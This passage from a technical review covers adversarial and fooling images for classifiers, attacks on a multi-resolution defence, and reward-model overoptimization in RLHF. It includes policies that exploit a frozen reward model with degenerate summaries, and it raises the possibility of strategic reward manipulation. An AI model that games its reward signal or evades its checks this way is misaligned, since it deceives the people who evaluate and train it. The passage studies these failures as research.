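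The 224 by 224 component could represent any image by itself, including noise, so the method, like Fourier coordinates, makes some images easier to reach without excluding the others. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why this prevents noise so effectively. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and quality varied between runs. Fort and Whitaker present example pictures rather than ratings by independent viewers, which is better evidence that recognizable results are possible than of how often they occur.

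The constraint removed the static but not the faults that can occur in a smooth, natural-looking image. For example, CLIP gives a high score to an image with the requested words written in it, and lettering is compatible with natural image statistics. To keep text out, Fort and Whitaker added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to the objective with a negative weight. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to stop several images from appearing on top of each other. Both additions corrected particular faults that people had noticed in the pictures.

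### What a recognizable result shows about the scorer

CLIP's weights were the same when the search produced noise and when it produced a volcano. The results differed because the search represented and transformed the image differently. Fort and Whitaker explain that CLIP reduces an image's 150,528 values to 512 numbers, so a huge number of different images must end up with nearly the same 512 numbers. Some of these images are natural pictures and others look like noise, and the score alone doesn't separate them.

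Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks built to recognize images also contain much of the knowledge needed to draw them. Their method supports this better than one that uses a generator trained on photographs, because such a generator could supply the volcano itself. Their constraint is a set of resolutions, which contains no information about volcanoes, so the shape of the plume and the landscape around it must come from CLIP. The constraint adds the smoothness and coherence that let people see these features.

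A scorer may have learned something useful even if a search against it produces an unrecognizable image. It may also guide a search to a good picture under one set of constraints but give static a higher score when those constraints are removed, so a recognizable result doesn't prove that the scorer is hard to fool.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether visualizations can be trusted even when they look meaningful. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations display anything. In one demonstration they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts, and added a small detector $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images from a visualization search. They then wired these into a new unit:

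$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

Here $k$ is a constant larger than either unit's response. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During a visualization search, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues altered the visualizations of the entire last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

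The trick works because a visualization search starts from noise and never passes through images that resemble photographs. The detector, a small network with six convolutional layers, was 99.5% accurate. It was nearly as accurate on images made from a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Turning off the random transformations didn't make the visualizations harder to detect either.

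Few developers would sabotage their own network like this, so a test on an unaltered network is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations inside an ordinary Inception-V1 when it processed photographs and when it processed visualizations of the same category. They ranked the units in each layer by activation and measured how similar the rankings were for two inputs, scaled so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 on average and two of different categories scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

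These visualizations came from the regularized method, with random transformations. The regularizers made the images easier for people to interpret, but the network still didn't process them like photographs. Unfamiliar content doesn't seem to explain the difference. Even in a collection of photographs chosen to exclude the ImageNet categories, two pictures of the same kind of object produced more similar activations than a visualization and a matching photograph did, except in the last few layers.

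The experiment covered ten categories in one older network. Some difference in the early layers is expected, because a visualization can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The low similarity in the middle layers is a more serious problem, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such image can reveal. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them. For any rule they use to predict the unit's response to other inputs, there is a function with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than that. The result holds for neural networks in general and for much simpler functions.

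This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such misleading functions. They cite earlier experiments in which people who saw a unit's visualizations could predict better than chance which of two photographs would activate it more, although real photographs that activated the unit helped more. Visualizations thus carry some information about a unit's ordinary behaviour. But a scorer's peak is weak evidence of how it scores other inputs, and good behaviour on photographs reveals little about what a search for the peak will find.

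### Errors inside a generator's range

A classifier might be reliable when a generator keeps the search among realistic images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched for errors among such images. They used two GANs that generate images of a requested category, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as airplanes and cats. An evolutionary algorithm changed the latent vector while the generator and classifier stayed frozen.

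This search ran in the opposite direction from a search for fooling images. It asked the generator for an airplane, say, and then looked for versions in which the classifier was unsure or wrong. The more successful of two objectives was

$$f(z) = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - p_k$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the category requested. The objective is highest when two wrong categories tie for first place.

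With this objective, the classifiers mislabeled 35% of the digit images generated during the search and 75% of the CIFAR-10 images. They had been over 99% and 94.4% accurate, respectively, on their original tasks. Many of the errors were confident, even though the objective scores a confident error lower than a tie. For airplanes alone, the classifier gave 103,491 images a wrong label with a probability above 90%, most often "cat" or "bird".

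These percentages include every image from a search for classifier errors, and many of those images are probably very similar. Nesmachnow and Toutouh chose generators whose images the classifiers usually got right, but they give no error rate for images drawn without a search, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. They state that people could classify all the images correctly but describe no test with human viewers, and checking the nearly three million CIFAR-10 images they count as successes would have taken a lot of work. If the generator was asked for an airplane but drew something that really looked like a bird, the classifier was right to label it a bird.

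That possibility matters because the generator is also a frozen network. It learned to produce realistic pictures from latent vectors sampled from a particular distribution, and nothing in the objective keeps the search near typical samples. The search may therefore have found weak spots in the classifier, the generator or both. A learned prior narrows the set of images a search can reach, but the search can also exploit the prior's errors.

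## Why classifiers are confident far from their training data

When shown static, a frozen classifier often gives a confident label, though it could assign equal probability to every class. Researchers have variously attributed this to what the training objective leaves out, the way many small weights add up, and the shape of the function that common networks compute. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about which networks are vulnerable and what training could fix.

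### Categories that extend beyond their examples

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that classifiers are confident far from their training data because of what they learn. A classifier is a discriminative model, which estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. To do this, it only needs boundaries between the categories. These boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, and photographs of lions fill a tiny part of the region labelled "lion". An image can therefore be deep inside that region and still be far from every photograph of a lion.

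Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by ear length, and its logit for "dog" over "cat" is twice the number of centimetres by which ear length exceeds 7.5. Ears of 10 centimetres give a logit of 5, or 99.3% confidence in "dog". Ears a metre long give a logit of 185, which is practical certainty, even though no dog has ears that long.

A generative model estimates the joint probability $p(x,y)$, which also gives the probability of the image, $p(x)$. Such a model could assign a very low $p(x)$ to an image with metre-long ears and discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this remedy but did not test it, because the generative models of the time couldn't handle images as large as ImageNet's.

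Early evidence for generative models as a remedy was poor. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that misclassified only 0.88% of MNIST digits, and small perturbations raised its error rate to 97.5%. They didn't test whether $p(x)$ would have flagged the altered digits, so the result shows only that generative training doesn't by itself protect the labels. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites two other projects in which generative models assigned high probability density to inputs unlike their training data.

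The hypothesis also doesn't explain why confidence far from the data is high rather than low, only why training doesn't prevent it from being high. Some discriminative classifiers have low confidence there. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point, so the logits level out and the probability spreads evenly when an input is far from all of these points. The high confidence of ordinary networks must therefore come partly from the kind of function they compute.

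### Many small effects in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. Take a linear classifier with two categories and an image of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 255. Each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 1 and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by 1. Each change adds 0.001 to the logit, and together they add

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 1 = 10$$

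If the logit rises from 0 to 10, the confidence rises from 50% to $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.99995. A change of 1 in 255 is too small to see. The effects of changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, and typically move the logit by only about 0.1.

If the weights on $n$ pixels have average size $m$, changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ can raise the logit by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

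Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly over wide ranges because these make training easier. If this near-linearity is what makes networks easy to fool, a single step along the gradient should be enough to cause an error. The fast gradient sign method takes such a step by moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. It was tested on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

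The linearity explanation also implies that fooling a classifier should require almost no search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to several classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit received more than 50% probability. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, on 59.8%, and an RBF network on none. To make a CIFAR-10 classifier assign a chosen label, they added one gradient step to the noise. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, so they called the evolutionary searches overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet.

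That noise, however, came from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half its values were negative, which no MNIST pixel can be. Hein and colleagues instead used blurred noise within the valid range. Ordinary networks gave it an average top confidence of 46% when trained on MNIST and 82.5% when trained on CIFAR-10. When a gradient search could alter the noise slightly, both averages rose to 100%. A classifier may thus assign fairly low confidence to random inputs within the valid range, even though a search can find confident errors close by.

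The linear explanation also accounts for errors that different networks share. Networks trained on the same data should learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one network's weights will often align with another's. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks agreed in only 54.3% of such cases.

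RBF networks resist fooling but have drawbacks. The one tested still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, though with an average confidence of 1.2%. Its units also can't recognize a digit that has moved or changed shape much. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks, but those that resisted perturbations fit even their training data badly.

### Scaling an input without limit

Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$ in region $l$, where each row of $V^l$ holds one category's weights.

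Now multiply an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The scaled image moves outward along a straight line. It can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and since there are finitely many, it eventually enters one and stays there. In that last region, category $k$ has the logit

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the category's row of weights. Each logit is now a straight line in $\alpha$, and the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit. If it gains 0.5 on every rival for each unit of $\alpha$ and the constants are equal, it leads by 16 once $\alpha$ reaches 32, which means 99.99% confidence among 1,000 categories. As $\alpha$ grows further,

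$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two categories have identical weights in any region. Identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the network still reaches the same confidence at a larger $\alpha$.

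Pixel values have a maximum, so a scaled image soon leaves the valid range, where the theorem no longer applies to real pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the idea by experiment. They multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then clipped the values to the valid range. The networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%, depending on the training data. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at full brightness, so a typical CIFAR-10 example is a nearly white picture with scattered specks.

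The proof requires a piecewise linear network, so it covers convolutional networks with ReLUs and pooling but not vision transformers, because attention isn't piecewise linear. The search by Gupta and colleagues still fooled a vision transformer in every category, so a network can evidently be easy to fool without being piecewise linear.

### Training for low confidence on noise

A direct remedy is to show the classifier noise during training and penalize any confidence in it. Hein and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss:

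$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a noise image and $p_k(u)$ is the confidence in category $k$. In CEDA, the simpler version, $\epsilon$ is zero and the network trains on the unmodified noise. In ACET, a gradient search first changes each pixel by up to 0.3 to find the nearby image with the highest confidence, and the network trains on that image. Noise made up half of the training images in both versions.

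The table gives the average top confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten categories, 10% is the lowest possible value.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of CIFAR-100 categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

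Neither method made the network less accurate on its original task. CEDA fixed the overconfidence only on plain noise, and a search starting from the noise still found confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly trained a maxout network until it made no errors on random noise, but one gradient step was enough to fool it again.

ACET withstood the search, which ran for 200 steps, compared with 40 in training. But the search was restricted to changes of 0.3 around the kind of noise used in training. Results on scaled noise were uneven. After the noise values had been moved back into the valid range, the ACET network for CIFAR-10 was over 95% confident on only 3.4% of the images, while the one trained on house numbers was that confident on 50.2%.

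The table's last row shows that training on noise didn't change the network's confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs of things outside the ten categories. Training on other photographs might change it, and a concurrent project cited by Hein and colleagues used existing image collections in place of noise. Nguyen and colleagues gave fooling images a category of their own, with mixed results.

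### Reading the logits as an energy

A classifier's logits can also supply the missing estimate of $p(x)$, if one treats each logit as an unnormalized log-probability of an image together with a label:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the softmax formula, so the classifier's labels and confidences don't change. The energy of an image is the negative logarithm of the sum over labels, so a more probable image has lower energy.

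Ordinary training doesn't make this $p(x)$ accurate. The usual loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies $p(x)$ by about 22,000. A search that raises the "lion" logit also raises $p(x)$, so the resulting static can have a far higher $p(x)$ than a photograph.

An energy model therefore needs extra training that raises the sum for photographs and lowers it for other images. $Z$ covers every possible image and can't be calculated directly, so this training usually has to find images with a high sum by searching against the current network. The training corrects errors that this search finds, but a different search, run later against the frozen model, may find others.

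### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the same kind of correction close to the photographs. It looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst small change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the allowed changes, such as all changes below a certain size. In each round, a gradient search finds a damaging $\delta$ for each photograph, and the network trains on the altered photograph with its correct label. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's confidence in its remaining errors still averaged 81.4%.

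Adversarial training also changes what gradient ascent produces. A network whose output must stay stable under small changes can't rely on faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, so a search has to make larger changes to raise a category's score. Those changes tend to be visible features of the category. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate pictures with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each search started from random colours drawn to match the statistics of the category's photographs and could move only a limited distance from them. The searches produced recognizable pictures without a generator or smoothness penalty. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses gradients from a robust classifier to steer an image generator.

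On ImageNet, the pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues beat those from BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, on one measure of quality but did much worse on another. The Inception Score runs generated images through a frozen classifier and is higher when the labels are confident and varied. Their pictures scored 259 and BigGAN's scored 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their pictures got 36.0 and BigGAN's got 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues note that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too, so they probably inflate the Inception Score by fooling its frozen classifier.

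The classifier behind these pictures correctly labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training also can't keep a classifier from relying on the wrong features. When Santurkar and colleagues used one robust classifier to turn horses into zebras, the search altered the background rather than the animal, apparently because the background was enough to tell the two categories apart.

### A defence built on several resolutions

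Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) hypothesized in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that a classifier that yields recognizable images might be robust, given that robust classifiers yield such images. They built a classifier around this hypothesis without adversarial training. The network receives each picture at four resolutions simultaneously, with random noise and small shifts. Separate linear classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers, because a perturbation that fools the last layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores by rescaling them so that no single layer can dominate and then taking, for example, each category's third-highest score.

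The tests used AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind the public leaderboard RobustBench, and no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range. A combination of several such classifiers kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best leaderboard entries. Adding light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, although the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images. Gradient ascent from a plain grey image also produced recognizable apples and faces, whereas with an ordinary network it produced noise.

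Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of this robustness came from gradient masking. The randomness and the CrossMax rule made the gradients unreliable, so the standard attacks stalled before finding damaging changes that were close by. Using the released code, they reproduced an accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A plain gradient attack with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, generated adversarial images against that version and tested them on the original, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging each gradient over many random draws, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%.

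Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the original attack code mistakenly measured each round's change from the previous round's output, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160/255. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier, still less than half of the original claim. The attackers didn't test the versions with adversarial training, whose code and weights weren't public.

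Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered pictures with a short list of labels and mostly chose the same labels as the network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two pictures are very little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that other successful perturbations had no visible meaning. They conclude that recognizable gradients are common in robust classifiers but don't show that a classifier is robust.

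### Robust classification in 2025 and 2026

Of the many defences proposed, Zhang and colleagues count three that have held up: adversarial training; certification, which proves a lower limit on robustness; and randomized smoothing, which combines a network's outputs for many noisy copies of an image. The multi-resolution classifier would have been a fourth if it had held up.

Progress on the main leaderboard, RobustBench, seems to have slowed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, uses 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) selects models from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, including one from 2020 that is 91.1% accurate on unaltered images and 65.87% accurate under attack. Even the 2024 record of 73.71% accuracy under attack leaves more than a quarter of small, simple photographs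 mislabeled after changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

The leaderboard limits how much a picture can be altered, so every altered picture stays close to a photograph. A classifier could get a perfect score and still give static a confident label, because no search in the test goes that far from a photograph.

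## How a policy exploits a frozen reward model

Training a policy against a frozen reward model has the same structure as searching for an image that a frozen classifier labels with high confidence.

| | Search for a fooling image | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Image classifier | Reward model |
| What it scores | An image | A prompt and an output |
| What the search changes | Pixels, or the numbers that encode them | The policy's weights |
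| How it finds improvements | Trial and error, or gradients through the classifier | Trial and error on sampled outputs |
| What restrains it | Regularizer and encoding | KL penalty and starting policy |
| How it fails | A confident label for an unrecognizable picture | A high reward for an output people dislike |

A policy already writes fluent text when training against the reward model begins, so its early samples resemble the outputs in the reward model's training data. The scores for these samples are fairly reliable, and a little training against them usually improves the policy's outputs. A pixel search that starts from static has no such useful early phase.

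Policy training also gets less information from the scorer. Text consists of separate tokens, which a search can't adjust by small amounts as it can a pixel, so the usual algorithms don't send gradients from the reward model back into the text. Training works out how to change the policy's weights $\phi$ from the scores of sampled outputs alone:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

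Each sampled output becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, so outputs that score below the estimate become less probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Training a policy against a frozen reward model is closer to evolutionary search than to gradient ascent, and it can reinforce only outputs that the policy writes. The lack of gradients from the reward model is weak protection by itself, since the SPOOF search fooled a vision transformer in all 1,000 categories without using the transformer's gradients.

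A policy answers every prompt with the same weights, which also affects which of the reward model's errors it can exploit. If an error raises the reward on only one post, the policy may never learn to exploit it, because updates from other posts move the weights in other directions. An error that raises the reward on every post is much easier to learn to exploit, because all the updates reinforce it. Policies should therefore tend towards tricks that work on every post, much as one unrecognizable image can match ten different captions in CLIP.

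### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty plays the part of the regularizer, and the formula already given for the best policy under it takes only a few steps to derive. For a prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

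Taking β outside and moving the reward into the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all outputs, and let $\pi^*$ be the numerator divided by $Z(x)$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

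The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full algebra. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

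In logarithms, the optimum is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

An image search that combines a classifier with a learned image prior has the same form, with $\log p(c \mid x)$ in place of $r/\beta$. But a log probability can't exceed zero, so if the classifier is already confident that a photograph shows a lion, static can score only slightly higher on this term. A reward has no such upper limit, and dividing it by a small $\beta$ magnifies any error in it.

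To see when errors take over, suppose the reward model overrates some set of nonsense outputs. The reference policy writes something from this set with total probability $e^{-M}$, and the reward for nonsense exceeds the reward for ordinary outputs by $\Delta$. Under the best policy, the odds of nonsense are

$$\frac{P^*(\text{nonsense})}{P^*(\text{ordinary})} = \frac{e^{-M}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1 - e^{-M}} \approx e^{\Delta/\beta - M}$$

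Nonsense makes up half of the best policy's outputs when the exponent is zero, which happens at $\beta = \Delta/M$. If $\Delta$ is 20, that threshold is 0.2 for $M = 100$ and 0.02 for $M = 1{,}000$. The share of nonsense changes abruptly near the threshold. With $M = 100$, it rises from less than 1% at $\beta = 0.21$ to more than 99% at $\beta = 0.19$.

The example treats all ordinary outputs as equally good. In reality, a lower β also favours the better ones, so $\Delta$ should measure how far nonsense outscores the ordinary outputs that the policy would otherwise produce. The threshold still depends on how overrated the worst outputs are relative to how improbable they were at the start, and developers rarely know this ratio.

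### How far training gets

Training may never reach this optimum. An output with probability $e^{-100}$, about 4 in $10^{44}$, would not appear in any feasible number of samples from the reference policy. Training can't reinforce what the policy never writes, so it may stop at a policy that writes sensible text even though the best policy under the objective would write nonsense.

But the policy changes as it trains. If an odd word raises the reward a little, training makes that word more common, and the policy's next samples are variations on text that is already slightly odd. After many such steps, the policy can often produce outputs that the reference policy would almost never have written.

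Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, using different values of β, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. The summaries improved with light optimization, but with further optimization the raters' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted more gains. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' judgments.

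One of these policies ended up at a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, so the divergence was about 5 nats per token, which means that a typical token was more than 100 times as probable as under the reference policy. The policy's summary of a post about a broken refrigerator begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer". All eight samples that Stiennon and colleagues print contain three question marks followed by the words "negatively effecting", then a misspelling of "thoughtwise" and an insult, and nearly all end with a plea for help. The same phrases appear whether the post is about a landlord, a colleague who watches Netflix at work or a girlfriend.

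Training on many prompts should favour this kind of trick, since one template raises the reward on all of them. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries are long and of low quality but still give the rough gist of each post. They resemble the "baseball" with red stitching more than they do static, because they keep some of the post's content alongside features that the reward model overrates.

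The final reward models did well on ordinary summaries. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the shorter version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. These tests used summaries like those people write, so they couldn't show how a reward model would score the output of a policy 250 nats away.

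Overoptimization also happens when the scorer isn't a neural network. ROUGE is a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they increased the number of candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with their reward models.

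### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human comparisons. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They defined its score as the true quality of an answer. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

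They optimized both by reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

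$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(g - h \log d)$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $g$ and $h$ depend on the reward model and its training data. A larger $b$ or $h$ makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at its peak.

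Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and had no derivation for them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite.

With larger reward models, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. In reinforcement learning, $g$ barely changed with the size of the reward model, while $h$ fell smoothly as the model grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times in training made no difference.

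The larger policy didn't exploit the reward model faster, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with different KL penalties. At a given distance from the initial policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It affected the gold score only by making training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early. The penalty seems to have changed only how far the policy went, unlike the regularizers in image searches, which changed which pictures the search found. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

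KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak true score.

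### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $s$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy score includes half a point of real quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

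Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to off-distribution outputs, where the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, much as a classifier may give a very high dog score to an image with metre-long ears. The explanation fits the curves, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause by measuring which outputs were off-distribution.

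The gold model is also an imperfect scorer, as the samples show. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. Since the gold and proxy models share an architecture and probably some errors, the experiment may understate how much people would dislike the optimized answers.

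Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating to more capable systems. Their curves may not hold for policies that can manipulate the reward model strategically, which theirs couldn't do.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The threshold $\beta = \Delta/M$ suggests asking how fast high rewards become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, answered this with the theory of heavy-tailed distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

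$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{ct}\, P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law such as $P(X > t) = t^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

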